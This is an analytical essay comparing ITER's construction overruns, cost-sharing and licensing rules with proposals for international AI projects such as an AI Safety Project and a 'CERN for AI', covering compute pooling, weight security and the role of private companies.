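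Crews lowered the seventh of the nine modules on 25 and 26 November 2026. They had to fit it between two modules already in the pit, with as little as 48 millimetres of clearance at the side (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). ITER expects to install the last two by early spring 2027, ahead of the mid-2027 target it still had in July 2026.

Crews have become much faster at the same job, so easier targets alone are unlikely to explain this progress. The next stage, aligning all nine sectors and welding them into a single chamber, will be harder.

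According to the accounts, Fusion for Energy had completed 69% of its construction obligations by the end of 2024. A year later, after switching to the new plan, it put the figure at 51%, even though it had delivered more parts. By then it had paid €12 billion towards construction and expected to pay another €11.4 billion.

### How much of the overrun comes from being international

Large projects usually cost more and take longer than planned, whoever builds them. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The nuclear power stations among them cost on average 120% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation.

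ITER looks fairly ordinary by that standard if measured from its 2010 plan, with Europe's construction cost about 140% above the estimate, but the overrun is close to 500% if measured from 2006. The 2006 baseline is fairer because Flyvbjerg and Gardner start from the decision to build, which ITER's members made when they signed the treaty. Much of the overrun, however, came from a first estimate that was never realistic for an unfinished design.

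Projects run by single countries have had similar overruns and delays. The French utility EDF began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, expecting to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 2012. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, after its cost estimate had risen to €13.2 billion. EDF had the backing of one government, decades of experience with reactors and the same nuclear regulator as ITER. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory that the United States built alone, cost roughly three times its first budget and opened years late.

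CERN's Large Hadron Collider, also an international project, kept much closer to its plan than ITER did. It started about three years late, and a review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost roughly a fifth more than expected. CERN had advantages that ITER lacked, including an existing tunnel, an experienced staff and a central budget into which its member states paid cash.

These cases are too few to separate the causes precisely, but they make it unlikely that the number of countries was ITER's main problem. ITER would probably have been late and over budget even with a single owner, because it was a new kind of nuclear machine with an unfinished design. The way its members chose to divide the work added to the overrun, but CERN's members had shown that an international project could be organized differently.

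## What AI proposals take from ITER, and what would have to change

Writers on AI governance tend to mention ITER and CERN together, although their members pay in different ways. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on both.

The project would be an international laboratory for research on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. It would have engineers, a large amount of computing power, and access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, add that it need not be intergovernmental and should draw on experts in companies and civil society. They expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it. Membership would have to broaden later for the results to influence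 AI development around the world.

They have two worries about the idea. First, it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most capable models (frontier developers), where they can work closely with the systems they are trying to make safe. Researchers could hold posts in both places, and the problem might shrink if safety work becomes a separate profession from development.

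The second worry is theft. A model consists of learned numbers called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Staff might copy them, imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an interface that returns only its answers. They need the weights to study its inner workings, but perhaps not the weights of the latest model.

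Ho and colleagues leave open whether such a project would be the best way to do safety research. Restricting membership to prevent theft, as they propose, also conflicts with their long-term aim, because it keeps out some of the countries that are supposed to trust the results. ITER would be of little use as a precedent for a project limited to close allies, because it is unusual mainly for including rivals.

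*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, lists ITER among the common examples of international joint research, with CERN, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. The review calls ITER and CERN "strictly intergovernmental", unlike the AI Safety Project. That describes ITER's voting members, but hundreds of companies build the machine. The review also notes that few people have criticized the joint research model at length.

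Neither paper examines how ITER has worked. Ho and colleagues name it three times but don't discuss its costs, delays or how its members divide the work. Maas and Villalobos mention it only in passing. The papers show that ITER is a familiar example, but they provide no evidence that its structure would suit AI.

Kaushik and Korda are among the few critics the review found. In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, an article for Vox, they reject the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI safety. They argue that the wartime atomic bomb programme had a single goal, whereas AI safety researchers have "ten thousand different ideas on what it means", as the Institute for Law & AI quotes them.

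ITER's engineers have a numerical target, a tenfold gain in power, and nobody can set a comparable one for safe AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy ITER closely. It is less serious for a shared laboratory like CERN, whose accelerators serve many experiments with different aims. A large stock of compute could similarly serve safety researchers who disagree with each other.

### Later proposals to pool compute

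Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, later set out a more ambitious plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. In this "CERN for AI", countries and companies would merge their most advanced work into one civilian project. The partners would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then combine their resources to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute its benefits around the world. Brundage mentions ITER only in a list of other possible analogies.

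Brundage suggests starting small. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Members could also make pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed. ITER's members made a much larger commitment at the start, with no right to leave for ten years. Compute makes a gradual start possible because 1% of a data centre is useful by itself, unlike 1% of a magnet. But a company that can raise its contribution in small steps can presumably lower it just as easily, so the partners would eventually need a firmer commitment.

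The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European version. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, more than Europe expects to spend on building ITER over three decades. The founding members would be European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, so the plan avoids the problem of working with rivals. The project would be a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form similar to that of Fusion for Energy. Its plan for research draws on America's ARPA agencies, which give individual programme directors money and wide freedom to choose projects.

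*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also starts from cost, and proposes a US-led partnership of companies and governments. The paper argues that frontier training runs have become too expensive for almost everyone except the largest technology companies, their partners and their Chinese equivalents. Building the cluster of chips typically costs about ten times as much as one training run. Allied governments could pool funds for the cluster, and the paper points out that companies already build oil fields and gas terminals for $20–50 billion.

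A global project could also be a way out of a treaty that limits AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers letting one international project go ahead while everyone else remains under the restrictions. With no competitors, the project could spend more time on safety. The paper warns that this would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state. ITER is no precedent for such a monopoly, because its members have always kept their own fusion programmes. They might never have signed a treaty that required them to close those programmes.

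Others think a scientific laboratory is the wrong comparison. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will probably have mainly commercial uses. It proposes Intelsat as a model, the international organization that governments founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Because Intelsat sold a service, its members had to agree on who would own the business and share its income, which ITER's members have never had to do because ITER won't sell anything.

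### A fixed design in a fast-moving field

ITER's members settled the basic design in 2001 because parts from different continents have to fit together. Even in fusion, settling it so early has left the project with older technology. ITER's magnets use superconductors that work only at a few degrees above absolute zero. Since 2001, manufacturers have learned to make long tapes of newer superconductors that can carry current in much stronger magnetic fields, which allows a smaller tokamak to reach similar conditions. An American company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), is building one. *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?*, an article in the newsletter The Fusion Report, calls CFS's design "significantly more advanced" and argues that ITER's lateness has made its results less distinctive. The article still describes ITER as a useful test of whether large magnets, tritium systems and remote maintenance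 work together in one machine.

AI models become outdated much faster than ITER's design. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued for ten years, the time ITER's founders allowed between signing the treaty and switching on the machine, the cost would fall by a factor of about 100,000. If the treaty specified which model to build, the project would finish with one that a small company could train by then.

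An AI treaty would therefore have to leave the choice of chips and research to the project's managers. The members could still agree in advance on things that stay useful for longer, such as the site, the power supply, physical security, the annual budget and the voting rules. Iotti's advice to finish the design before starting would apply to the buildings but not to the research. The political disadvantage is that ITER's governments knew at the beginning which orders their industries would get, whereas governments joining an AI project with an open research programme would not.

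A joint AI project would also need an easier way to close than ITER has. Brundage accepts that such a project might turn into an ineffective bureaucracy and asks how its members could wind it down gracefully. ITER can end early only if every member agrees. That rule protects a half-built reactor from being abandoned, but in an AI project it could tie up money and scarce researchers after the project had fallen behind other AI developers.

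### Shared know-how and secret weights

ITER's members can share a great deal of knowledge because knowledge alone is not enough to build a tokamak. A country with the drawings for a superconducting magnet still needs a factory, trained staff and years of practice to make one, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

ITER's licensing rules, which let a departing member keep what it has learned, would be dangerous if they covered model weights. If every member of an AI project received a copy of the weights, one of them could leave with the project's most valuable asset, and the others could never get it back. The members should never receive the weights. Their researchers could instead use the models at the project's site or through a controlled connection that the project can switch off when a member leaves.

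Other knowledge could follow ITER's rules more closely. Ho and colleagues want the project to publish findings that matter for safety and to license commercially valuable inventions to members at affordable prices, much as ITER combines open research results with commercial licences. Some safety findings would be difficult to handle because publishing them also creates risks. For example, a report on how to get past a model's safeguards helps other developers repair theirs, but it also helps attackers.

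Brundage would go further and divide technical secrets among teams, so that one leaker could reveal only part of the method, but also worries that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. ITER's engineers need the opposite, because a team building one part has to know a lot about the parts next to it. An AI project could probably separate its teams more than ITER can, as long as some inspectors from every member could see the whole project.

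### Paying in chips

An AI project on ITER's model might ask its members to contribute chips instead of money. The open-source group LAION has proposed an international research facility with 100,000 or more chips, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If a project of similar size needed 110,000 chips, the host would supply 50,000 and each of the other six members 10,000 under ITER's construction shares.

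These shares would not match the current distribution of compute. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, but each pays one-eleventh of ITER's construction cost. The host's share would most naturally go to the United States, which Brundage would like to see lead the project. China would then have to accept American control of almost half the chips, and perhaps of the building that housed all of them.

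Different delivery dates cause another problem. Suppose the six smaller contributors deliver first, and the host delivers two years later with chips that are twice as fast. Together the 110,000 chips could do as much work as 160,000 of the older ones. But the simplest way to train a large model gives every chip an equal share of the work, and all of them wait for the slowest. The faster chips would be idle half the time, so the project would lose almost a third of its capacity. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving the faster chips more work, but that complicates every training run.

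Members would also have a reason to deliver late if an AI project gave fixed credit for a fixed amount of computing, as ITER does for its parts, because computing gets cheaper every year. The project could prevent this by revaluing contributions annually or by crediting members for each month of computing they provide.

The chips might also fail to work together. Chips training a single model have to exchange results constantly, and connections between countries are much slower than those inside a data centre. Chinese chips need different software from American ones, and US export controls limit which chips China can receive. The Centre for Future Generations recommends one to five compute hubs for its European project. Seven national sites would be better suited to work that researchers can divide into separate jobs, such as testing finished models. Much safety research can be divided this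 way, so Ho's project could use scattered chips more easily than Brundage's.

A joint AI project could withstand the loss of a smaller member's contribution more easily than ITER can. A faulty vessel sector stopped ITER's assembly, but if one of the smaller members withheld its 10,000 chips, the AI project would lose only 9% of its capacity. The greater danger is that a host could seize the chips and use them for something else the next day, whereas a host that seized a partly built tokamak could do little with it.

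The strongest argument against contributing chips instead of cash is that most members would gain little from it. ITER's system brings work to members' own factories, but only a few countries can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so most members would buy them abroad and pass them on. They might as well pay cash and let the project buy one type of chip for one site. Members that want work for their own industries could supply buildings, power equipment or staff, which don't have to match each other as closely as chips do.

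### Private companies in fusion and AI

ITER's founders did not have to compete with companies for the lead in fusion. Governments had paid for most of the research since the 1950s, and the companies that raised billions in the 2020s built on that work. CFS grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the US government had funded tokamak experiments for decades. Its physicists predicted the performance of their machine, SPARC, partly with formulas that researchers had derived from publicly funded tokamaks and used to design ITER.

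Private companies have missed dates too. CFS originally set 2025 as the date by which it would get more power out of SPARC's plasma than it put in, but by that year it had moved the target to 2027. Helion, another American company, planned to produce net electricity in 2024 with a machine that it only began operating around the end of that year. These delays are much shorter than ITER's, but the companies are also attempting less in each machine. SPARC's pulses, for example, will last about ten seconds, while ITER's are meant to last several minutes.

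ITER now tries to help these companies, and some technology companies help ITER in return. At a workshop at Cadarache in April 2025, Microsoft Research and two smaller companies presented uses of AI in fusion, according to Computer Weekly's *Fusion and AI*. People from NVIDIA and NTT Data spoke at a similar event a year later. ITER says that fusion data are scarce, expensive to produce and scattered across old computer systems. A public project with a unique machine can therefore offer companies measurements they can't get elsewhere.

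AI companies have the models, most of the chips and many of the best researchers. Brundage describes AI as "born" private, unlike nuclear energy, which began in government programmes. Private fusion companies had raised a total of about $10 billion by the middle of 2025, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, as Petropoulos and colleagues report. That is roughly three times Europe's total cost for building ITER.

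A joint AI project would therefore depend on companies for something that governments cannot simply order from a factory. Brundage suggests that companies might cooperate to avoid harsher regulation or nationalization, to earn money, to gain prestige, or because they believe it is right. The financial argument is convincing for companies that sell chips or build data centres. It is weaker for frontier developers, which would be giving outsiders access to their most valuable asset and might be helping to build a competitor. For them, the prospect of regulation is probably the stronger motive.

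Governments could make safety researchers' access to models a condition of a licence or a public contract, then offer that access to the project as an in-kind contribution. Only the few countries with frontier developers could do this, and the others would have to contribute money, staff or compute. Competition law is another obstacle, since Brundage expects companies would need special permission for at least some of this cooperation.
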